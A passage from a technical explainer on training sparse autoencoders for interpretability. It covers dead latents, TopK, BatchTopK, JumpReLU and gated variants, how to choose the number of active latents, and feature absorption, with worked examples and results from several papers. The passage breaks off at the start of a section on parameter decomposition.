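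Rescaling activations doesn't change a penalty on the number of active latents, because a positive activation stays positive when it is scaled down. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty for rescaling to reduce, and Gao and colleagues describe normalising its decoder directions as optional, though it slightly improved their reconstruction error. One possible reason is that TopK compares activations across latents. Doubling one latent's encoder weights and halving its decoder direction leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged but moves it up the ranking, so the ranking reflects the latents' contributions only if all decoder directions have the same length.

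### Why dead latents stay dead

Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one input, and $w_i$ the encoder weights of latent $i$. The gradients of the standard loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\,(\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot r)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\, r .$$

Both are zero when $z_i$ is negative. This is the flat region described in the first section, and the penalty has no gradient there either.

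The first formula also suggests how latents become inactive. An active latent's activation rises only if $2\,d_i \cdot r > \lambda$, meaning that its direction accounts for enough of the current error. The projection of the error onto a random direction in 512 dimensions is typically about 4% of the error's length. Early in training, the penalty can therefore outweigh the reconstruction term for many latents and push their pre-activations below zero before they have learned to represent anything. In *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan report that most latents in very wide SAEs ended up firing very rarely and with no obvious interpretation.

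TopK adds a second way for latents to die. Even a latent with a positive pre-activation gets no gradient if it never ranks among the top $k$ on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) distinguish this from the first way in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao and colleagues, who count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. Dead latents shrink the dictionary, so an SAE with 32,000 latents can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of them are dead.

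Resampling, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed inputs. This moves a latent out of the flat region directly, without needing a gradient. AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, creates a gradient instead. Like the extra loss term mentioned in the first section, it fits dead latents to the remaining error, using the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations (usually 512):

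$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}} .$$

Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains only the activations of the chosen dead latents. These activations are nonzero in the second reconstruction, so the latents' encoder and decoder weights get a gradient again. The term has a small weight in the total loss, typically 1/32, and adds about 10% to the computation. It depends on the main reconstruction because its target is the error the main reconstruction leaves. Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with an encoder initialised to the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

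AuxK, however, can't directly help latents with negative pre-activations. Simon and colleagues point out that it applies ReLU before the second reconstruction, so these latents still get no gradient. It does help latents with positive pre-activations that are too small to be selected by TopK. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes a different auxiliary term, which acts on the pre-activations of latents that haven't fired in the current batch and can in principle affect negative pre-activations too.

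### Gated SAEs

The L1 penalty does two jobs at once, since it decides which latents fire and also reduces the activations of those that do. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two. A gate decides whether a latent is on, and a second path estimates how strongly:

$$\tilde{f} = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big), \qquad \pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} .$$

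The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The two paths share their encoder directions, up to a learned scale for each latent.

The gate's output is a step function, which is flat on both sides of zero, so neither the reconstruction error of $\tilde f$ nor a penalty on the gate's output would produce a gradient through the gate. Penalising $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)$ instead does give the gate a gradient, but one that only lowers $\pi$. The bias $b_{\text{gate}}$ affects the reconstruction only through the step, so the penalty alone would drive it down until every gate closed. The resulting code would be empty, even though an empty code has a high reconstruction error and the loss includes that error. An enabling term therefore has to give the trivial solution a high loss and also supply a gradient to the parameters that the dependent term is changing.

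The gated loss therefore has a third term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f})\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2 .$$

The last term measures the error in reconstructing the input from the gate's pre-activations alone, which trains the gate to open for latents that help reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient updates the encoder but not the decoder. The copy is frozen because the penalty shrinks these pre-activations, and training the decoder on them made performance worse.

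Running the decoder twice raises the computation per training step by 50%, but gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. When the researchers corrected only the shrinkage in an ordinary SAE, keeping its directions fixed, they recovered a small part of the improvement, so most of it apparently came from learning better directions. In a blinded study, human raters found the gated latents at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones, but the researchers couldn't establish that they were more interpretable.

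### JumpReLU and the count of active latents

With shared directions, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a JumpReLU activation, which passes $z$ unchanged above a threshold $\theta$ and outputs zero below it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train this version directly, with a separate threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0, \qquad f_i = z_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > \theta_i] .$$

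On any one input, a tiny change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes whether the latent fires, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the threshold. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because raising the threshold switches off the few inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average rise in squared error from switching off latent $i$ when its pre-activation is right at the threshold, and let $p_i(\theta_i)$ be the density of pre-activations there. Then

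$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = (\Delta_i - \lambda)\, p_i(\theta_i) .$$

If switching the latent off adds less error than the $\lambda$ it removes from the sparsity penalty, gradient descent raises the threshold. For a latent that acts alone and has a unit-length direction, the added error is $\Delta_i = \theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. This is the hard thresholding of the previous section, but with the full squared error instead of half of it.

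Training estimates this gradient from the pre-activations in the batch that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because fewer pre-activations fall inside it, while a wider one makes it more biased. The researchers settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of one.

In JumpReLU SAEs, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. It gives the encoder and decoder no gradient, so only the reconstruction loss trains their directions. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss or resampling. This isn't guaranteed in other settings, because a latent whose pre-activations all lie well below its threshold gets no gradient from either loss term.

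The same technique can train other losses that count active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used the penalty $\lambda(\|f\|_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which changes the trivial solution. The penalty is $\lambda$ for an empty code and zero for any code with the target number of active latents, however badly that code reconstructs the input.

### Replacing the weight with a count

A TopK SAE has no sparsity term. Its loss is

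$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big) .$$

When the number of active latents is fixed at $k$, training can't give up accuracy for a sparser code, so the loss no longer favors the all-zero solution. Reconstruction still depends on sparsity through the choice of $k$, and it becomes trivial again as $k$ approaches the number of coordinates in $x$. Gao and colleagues found that with 512 active latents on GPT-2 small, the latents fired densely and matched known features less well.

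Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the count to a whole batch. For $B$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest activations overall, wherever they occur, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \|X - \hat{X}\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

A made-up example with two inputs shows how TopK and BatchTopK differ. The first input has activations 5, 4 and 3, and the second has 1, 0.5 and 0.2, all on perpendicular unit vectors, with $k = 2$. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first input and 1 and 0.5 on the second, for a total squared error of $3^2 + 0.2^2 = 9.04$. BatchTopK also keeps four activations, but it picks the largest across both inputs, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1, for an error of $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$.

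Fixing the number of active latents still implies a weight on sparsity. *Priors in Time* (2025) analyses the count as a constraint whose Lagrange multiplier acts as a penalty on each active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, an L0 penalty keeps an activation $a$ if $a^2 > \lambda$. To reproduce TopK's choice, $\lambda$ must be between 9 and 16 on the first input but between 0.04 and 0.25 on the second. A single value between 0.25 and 1 reproduces BatchTopK's choice on both.

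The BatchTopK rule makes an input's code depend on the other inputs in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents. On GPT-2 small, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per input. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) instead sets $k$ for each input, using a linear probe that predicts how complex the text is.

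The penalty weight $\lambda$ needed to reach a given number of active latents also varies between models. To match BatchTopK at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with $\lambda$ at 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but at 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. No single factor converts one set of values to the other. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely used software library, nonetheless calls JumpReLU state of the art and possibly better than BatchTopK, but warns that it may be trickier to train.

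### Dead latents in 2026

Auxiliary losses now eliminate most dead latents in many models. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings for medical search. Adding an auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$.

Dead latents are harder to eliminate when codes are very sparse. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used the same kind of loss and found that SAEs with small $k$ took much longer to revive their latents, and that some never revived them all. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at 15 active latents per input than at higher counts, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, which the paper takes as a sign of poor local minima. If so, they result from training missing a better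 solution rather than from a complete lack of gradient.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced a collapse in reconstruction on one model to resampling dead latents without resetting their learned thresholds. Every run that also reset the thresholds was stable, while the others all became at least partly unstable.

Simon and colleagues explain why identical settings left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. The cause is the difference in the models' average activations. Suppose one activation coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is $-0.01$ starts with a pre-activation near $-10$ on every input, so it is dead before training begins. A latent with weight $+0.01$ starts near $+10$ and fires on every input.

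They measure this with $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents that start with negative pre-activations on all of 100,000 inputs is

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 30% at $\gamma = 8$, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK kills many more, because the latents most aligned with the mean win every competition. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with death by TopK.

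In their synthetic runs at $\gamma = 20$, latents that had lost the TopK competition revived within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK. Latents below zero recovered only as $b_{\text{dec}}$ slowly learned the mean, and never recovered when the researchers froze that bias. AuxK mostly kept other latents from falling below zero while these revived, and did not speed up the revival. This explains why it helps at moderate $\gamma$ and much less at high $\gamma$.

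Starting $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the centre of the activations can prevent dead latents. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. The surviving latents were also more useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Centring was not enough on the genomic model Evo1, where four directions hold 99% of the variance and 58% of latents stayed dead. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction eliminated those dead latents too.

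Chaudhry and colleagues locate the cause in the dictionary instead, and call the result feature starvation. When two directions are nearly parallel, the best L1 code can change abruptly. If they are one degree apart, moving $x$ by less than 2% of its length can shift the whole activation from one latent to the other. A one-layer encoder can't follow many such changes, and the paper argues that training ends up pushing the affected latents below zero. The squared penalty in their variant, which the previous section mentioned, favours sharing the activation between similar latents:

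$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \|f\|_2^2 .$$

For a fixed dictionary and fixed $w_i$, the paper proves that the best code then changes by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in $x$. At the paper's setting of $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, this factor is about 35, compared with about 81 in the one-degree example. During training, however, the weights $w_i$ adapt and are smaller for latents that fire strongly.

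| Model | Active latents (target) | Dead, TopK | Dead, Chaudhry and colleagues | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, Chaudhry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70m | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-70m | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
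| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The new loss keeps more latents alive than TopK in every row except the first, but it reconstructs worse in every row. On Llama at 32 active latents, it explains less than half as much variance as TopK, which is a lot of reconstruction to lose for more live latents. The TopK baselines ran without any auxiliary loss, so the comparison doesn't show that the new loss has an advantage over TopK as people normally train it.

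The two explanations may overlap. In the synthetic test from the previous section, where most TopK latents died, the true directions shared a large common component. If the 16 active directions on each input all have strength 1, that component adds up to a constant offset of length about 15, while the rest of the activation varies by only about 1.3. This gives $\gamma \approx 12$, which is high enough for Simon and colleagues' formulas to predict mass death under TopK. Subtracting the mean from the same data before training would separate the two causes, because it removes the offset but leaves the true directions as nearly parallel as before.

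## What happens to sparse autoencoders as the sparsity setting varies

In theory, a code can change smoothly or in jumps as its sparsity weight varies. To find out which happens in practice, researchers run sweeps, training the same SAE at several values of $\lambda$ or several target numbers of active latents, and usually plot reconstruction error against L0.

### A curve with no knee

Cunningham and colleagues varied the L1 weight on SAEs for an MLP layer and plotted the share of variance left unexplained against the average number of active latents. The curve was smooth, with no "bump" or "knee". If activations were sums of a definite set of features, one might expect a bend where the SAE has found exactly that set, because adding latents would explain little more variance and removing any would leave much more unexplained. The researchers took the lack of a bend as some evidence that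 there is no single correct way to decompose activations, and said that confirming this would need many more experiments.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found the same trade-off on GPT-2 small. They then tested the latents on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". In a good SAE, the strongest latent should be the same for both sentences if the word has the same meaning, and different if it doesn't. Plain ReLU SAEs scored best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The last two were designed to improve the trade-off curve, but a better curve did not bring better latents in this test. By default, the SAEs were trained on sentences from the same dataset, so the ranking might differ for SAEs trained on ordinary text.

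### Below the true number of active features

Checking whether an SAE has found the right features requires knowing what they are, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built synthetic activations from known directions. Their larger example has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features' firings. The most common feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. They call the average number of features active at a time, 11, the true L0.

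They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the latents matched the true features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent mixed several features.

The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features, and also limited to 5 active latents, had 4.88. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 tested below 11, so anyone choosing between the two by their error at the same L0 in that range would reject the one with the correct features.

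A small example from the paper shows why mixing lowers the error. Two perpendicular features, $u$ and $v$, each have strength 1 when active. Only $u$ is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents point along $u$ and $v$, the SAE reconstructs only one of the two features when both are active, for an average error of 0.4 across all inputs. Tilting the first latent to $0.6u + 0.4v$, rescaled to length one, raises the error on inputs with only $u$ from 0 to 0.308 but lowers the error on inputs with both from 1 to 0.077, so the average falls to 0.154.

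Moving the other latent works even better. If the first latent stays on $u$ and the second points along $u+v$, the error is zero, because $v$ never appears without $u$ in this example. Feature absorption produces the same dictionary, as described below.

The decoder gradient from the previous section gives a more general rule (this derivation is not in the paper). Averaged over inputs, the gradient on direction $d_i$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i r]$, where $r$ is the reconstruction error. Once the biases have settled, $r$ averages to zero, so the gradient equals

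$$-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, r).$$

When L0 is too low, some active features have no active latent, so they end up in $r$. Training adds some of a missing feature's direction to $d_i$ if the feature tends to fire together with latent $i$, and subtracts some if the two rarely fire together.

This matches what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw in a smaller example with five features and a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, and the latents for the other four each picked up a positive amount of it. When the correlation was $-0.4$, they picked up a negative amount, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The paper also proves that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use. That proof leaves out the biases and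 always gives positive mixing, so it doesn't account for the negative amounts.

Negative mixing is especially hard to interpret. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative Harry Potter component because the two topics rarely occur together. Steering a model by adding that latent to its activations would also push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

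Mixing began at a definite point, but without a jump. It rose steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns seem to show hysteresis, depending on where L0 started as well as where it ended. In the 50-feature example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, then trained for another 5,000. Runs that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but runs that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixed latents are in a local minimum. The last 5,000 steps may also have been too few to escape it.

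The results for JumpReLU SAEs come closest to showing a regime in $\lambda$ itself, because L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. If every true feature reduces the error by much more than it adds to the L0 penalty, and every spurious latent reduces it by much less, $\lambda$ can change a lot without changing the code. A TopK sweep can't show this plateau because the researcher sets L0 directly.

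### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the decoder. For an SAE with $h$ latents, it is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

If two otherwise perpendicular latents have both absorbed some of a third feature, with coefficients 0.3 and 0.4, their cosine becomes 0.12, so mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features had only 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped.

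They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check, they ran over 100 sparse probing tasks, which involve predicting a property of the text from a handful of latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and probing worked best near that L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and closer to 250–300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

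An L0 of 200 isn't correct for every SAE. An SAE with only 25 latents, trained on the 50-feature data, did best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even one SAE may have no single correct L0. On Gemma, some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU may have degraded less at high L0 because it has a separate threshold for each latent.

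Evidence from another task on the same model points to lower values. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured how well single latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, identify the first letter of a word. The best results came at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. At lower L0, the latents missed many words that began with their letter but rarely fired on other words, and at higher L0 the reverse was true. The best value also varied between letters. *SynthSAEBench* found a similar trade-off on synthetic data. The two estimates for Gemma don't directly contradict each other, because they come from SAEs with different architectures and widths, but they show that the best L0 depends on what the latents are used for.

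Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some $c_{\text{dec}}$ curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

Setting L0 correctly also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE a matching 3,200 latents and target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries) explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, so the features in that version could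 be found.

### A sweep that never reached the true features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran an experiment to map where an SAE recovers true features and where it merges them. The data has 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature normally fires on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. Some features are paired so that one, the child, can fire only when the other, its parent, does. The nesting fraction $\gamma$ is the share of features in such pairs.

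The full grid has 165 settings, combining 11 values of $\gamma$, five L1 weights and three dictionary sizes. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs at each of ten settings. These were plain ReLU SAEs whose loss was half the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Each run had 200,000 updates, and every update used the whole training set of 262,144 inputs.

An SAE achieved full recovery if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and it contained a merge if one latent lay close to a combination of two features. None of the 200 runs did either. The reconstructions were almost perfect, with a squared error of roughly 0.1% or less of the activations' squared length, but the codes had 10 to 28 times too many active latents. Plascencia calls this combination a diffuse phase.

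The ten settings include a sweep over the L1 weight with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 256 latents:

| $\lambda$ | Median best cosine | True features with a cosine of at least 0.90 (of 256) | Density relative to the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.472 | 2.2 | 13.2× |
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.512 | 9.6 | 12.4× |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.572 | 15.4 | 12.8× |
| $3\times10^{-3}$ | **0.727** | **23.1** | 19.0× |
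| $10^{-2}$ | 0.584 | 0.0 | 20.1× |

The median is over the true features, each scored by its best-matching latent. By a rough calculation, a random dictionary of this size would score about 0.35, so the SAEs learned something about the features at every weight. Alignment with the true features peaked at a penalty weight of $3\times10^{-3}$ and then fell. A larger penalty also didn't make the codes sparser, since the two largest weights produced the densest ones. However, the density counts every activation above $10^{-8}$, including many that may be too weak to matter.

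When Plascencia doubled the number of updates at the best weight, the median barely changed, going from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, the usual method, reached 0.739 in about a sixty-fourth of the time. This was fast enough to run the whole grid, and none of those 3,300 runs had a full recovery or a merge either. Recovery was impossible in 1,100 of them, which had only 128 latents for 256 features. In the other 2,200, the best setting matched an average of 4.6% of the true features.

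The paper's conclusion is worded too strongly where it describes every learned direction as bounded away from every true feature. In fact, 44 of the 200 full-batch runs matched at least one feature, with 215 matches in total. There are further limits to what the result shows:

- It covers one set of true directions and one SAE design, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.
- The criteria are strict: a run with 255 of 256 features would not count as a recovery.
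- Nesting a feature also makes it 32 times rarer, so the small effect of $\gamma$ on alignment is hard to interpret.

The weights are also small for these features. By the soft-thresholding formula, a latent of strength 1 loses only 1% of its activation at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ and would stay active up to $\lambda = 1$, so the sweep doesn't show what happens at 0.03 or 0.1. Small weights can be enough in an easier problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues recovered four independent features perfectly with a weight of $3\times10^{-5}$, but their features were perpendicular and far fewer than the number of dimensions.

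Training may also have missed better solutions than the diffuse ones at these weights. All the runs started from random initializations. Starting some from the true dictionary, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did in their five-feature example, would help settle this.

### Sparsity pressure after reconstruction is satisfied

Feature absorption happens when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and the letter has to activate both. If the "short" latent also contains the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the letter's latent off for this word and produce the same output with one active latent instead of two. Someone who looks only at examples where the letter's latent fires would see a "starts with S" feature and miss words like "short", where it stays off.

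Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the L1 penalty at no cost in reconstruction. Let $u$ be the parent direction and $v$ the child direction, both with strength 1 when active. A number $\delta$ from 0 to 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent absorbs. If the decoder directions have length one, they are

$$d_1 = u, \qquad d_2 = \frac{v + \delta u}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} .$$

When only the parent is active, the first latent has activation 1. When both are active, activations of $f_1 = 1-\delta$ and $f_2 = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ give

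$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v ,$$

so the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty on these inputs is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The proof in the paper lets $d_2$ grow longer, so there the penalty falls further, from 2 to 1. Fixing the length, which prevents the rescaling escape, therefore reduces the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it.

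Making $\lambda$ smaller doesn't remove absorption either. The reconstruction error is zero for every degree of absorption $\delta$, so any positive weight on the sparsity penalty, however small, favours full absorption. This is another case of the lexicographic limit, in which sparsity only decides between dictionaries with the same minimal error, and here it favours the less interpretable dictionary.

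In the toy experiment, the parent feature fired on 25% of inputs and the child feature on 5%, always with the parent. The SAE absorbed the parent completely. At the same $\lambda$, it had recovered all four features when they fired independently, so the absorption came from the data rather than from $\lambda$.

The reconstruction term counteracts this if the parent's strength varies. The child's latent then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ of $u$, and the parent's latent has to supply the rest. It can do this only while the parent is stronger than $\delta$, because activations can't be negative. In a run with varying parent strength, when both features had strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22. Both numbers fit the formulas above with $\delta \approx 0.78$. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent switched off,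 which also fits the formulas.

The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its main "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", but a latent for that word does. The word's latent contains about a fifth as much of the letter direction as the main latent, but activates about five times as strongly. Removing the word's latent from the model's activations had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the letter direction from that latent.

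In feature absorption, the latent for a general "parent" feature fails to fire on some inputs where the feature is present, because a more specific latent represents it instead. "A is for Absorption" reports this in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, so raising L0 can reduce it. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty but still show absorption, because they limit the number of active latents, and dropping the parent's latent frees a place for another that can reduce the error. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where the parent's latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together.

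### How a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out a case where the best code jumps. Suppose $k$ related features, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each is the sum of a shared direction and its own perpendicular part of squared length $\alpha^2$. With one latent per feature, the reconstruction is perfect and an L0 penalty costs $\lambda k$. A single latent for the shared direction costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent becomes cheaper at

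$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

They call this absorption, but here the child features disappear from the code, whereas in the "short" example the parent's latent stays off.

When $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and $k = 4$, the critical weight is $\lambda_c = 0.333$, and both pure codes have a total loss of 1.333 there. A compromise that uses the shared latent and one individual latent has an error of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.667, for a total of 1.417. The paper shows that no such compromise ever has a lower loss than both pure codes, so as the weight rises past $\lambda_c$, the best of these codes switches directly from four active latents to one.

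The jump comes at a different weight for each $k$: 0.5 for two active features, 0.375 for three and 0.333 for four. Suppose the inputs are split equally among these three cases, and the dictionary contains both the shared and the individual latents. As $\lambda$ rises, the average L0 falls from 3 to 2 to 1.33 to 1. With thousands of families that differ in $\alpha$, these steps would blur into a smooth curve.

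In exact calculations on synthetic data, the switch fell within 15% of the formula's prediction in all 30 settings tested. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues predicted a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower for their preregistered measure, but it was $+0.41$. They then developed a new measure and fixed it before testing it on unseen groups of words at two layers of Pythia-160m, where the correlations were $-0.61$ and $-0.91$. However, this measure compares word groups within a fixed SAE, so the results don't show that a dictionary switches as its sparsity setting changes.

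A curve can also stay smooth because the features change with little effect on either axis. In the four-feature toy model, full absorption lowers the average L0 from 0.40 to 0.35 and leaves the error unchanged. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) varied the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of an SAE trained on a toy model with 22 well-represented features. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.003 to 0.01 increased the error by 8%, while the share of features recovered rose from 0.15 to 0.23. The change in recovery is uncertain because each setting had three runs, but the share was 0.77 at an L0 of about 4, and TopK recovered all 22 features.

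The smooth curve from Cunningham and colleagues is evidence against a sudden collapse of the whole dictionary within the range they swept, since a collapse would have shown up in both the error and L0. The curve is also consistent with many small switches, or a gradual move away from the right features.

Widely spaced settings can also hide a jump. In Plascencia's sweep, the number of true features with a cosine of at least 0.90 fell from 23 at $\lambda = 3\times10^{-3}$ to none at $10^{-2}$. Either a steady decline or a sudden loss could produce those two results. Telling them apart would require testing more values of $\lambda$ in that interval.

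## Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity in parameter decomposition

An SAE's loss doesn't require the dictionary elements to sum to a particular target, so a wider dictionary can keep splitting features into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition requires its components to sum to the trained network's weights. This rules out some trivial solutions, but the remaining loss terms must exclude the others.

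### APD's losses and training passes

APD writes all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for $C$ vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length. A component can therefore involve several layers at once. For each input $x$, a switch $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is in use and 0 if it isn't. Braun and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simp}},$$

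where

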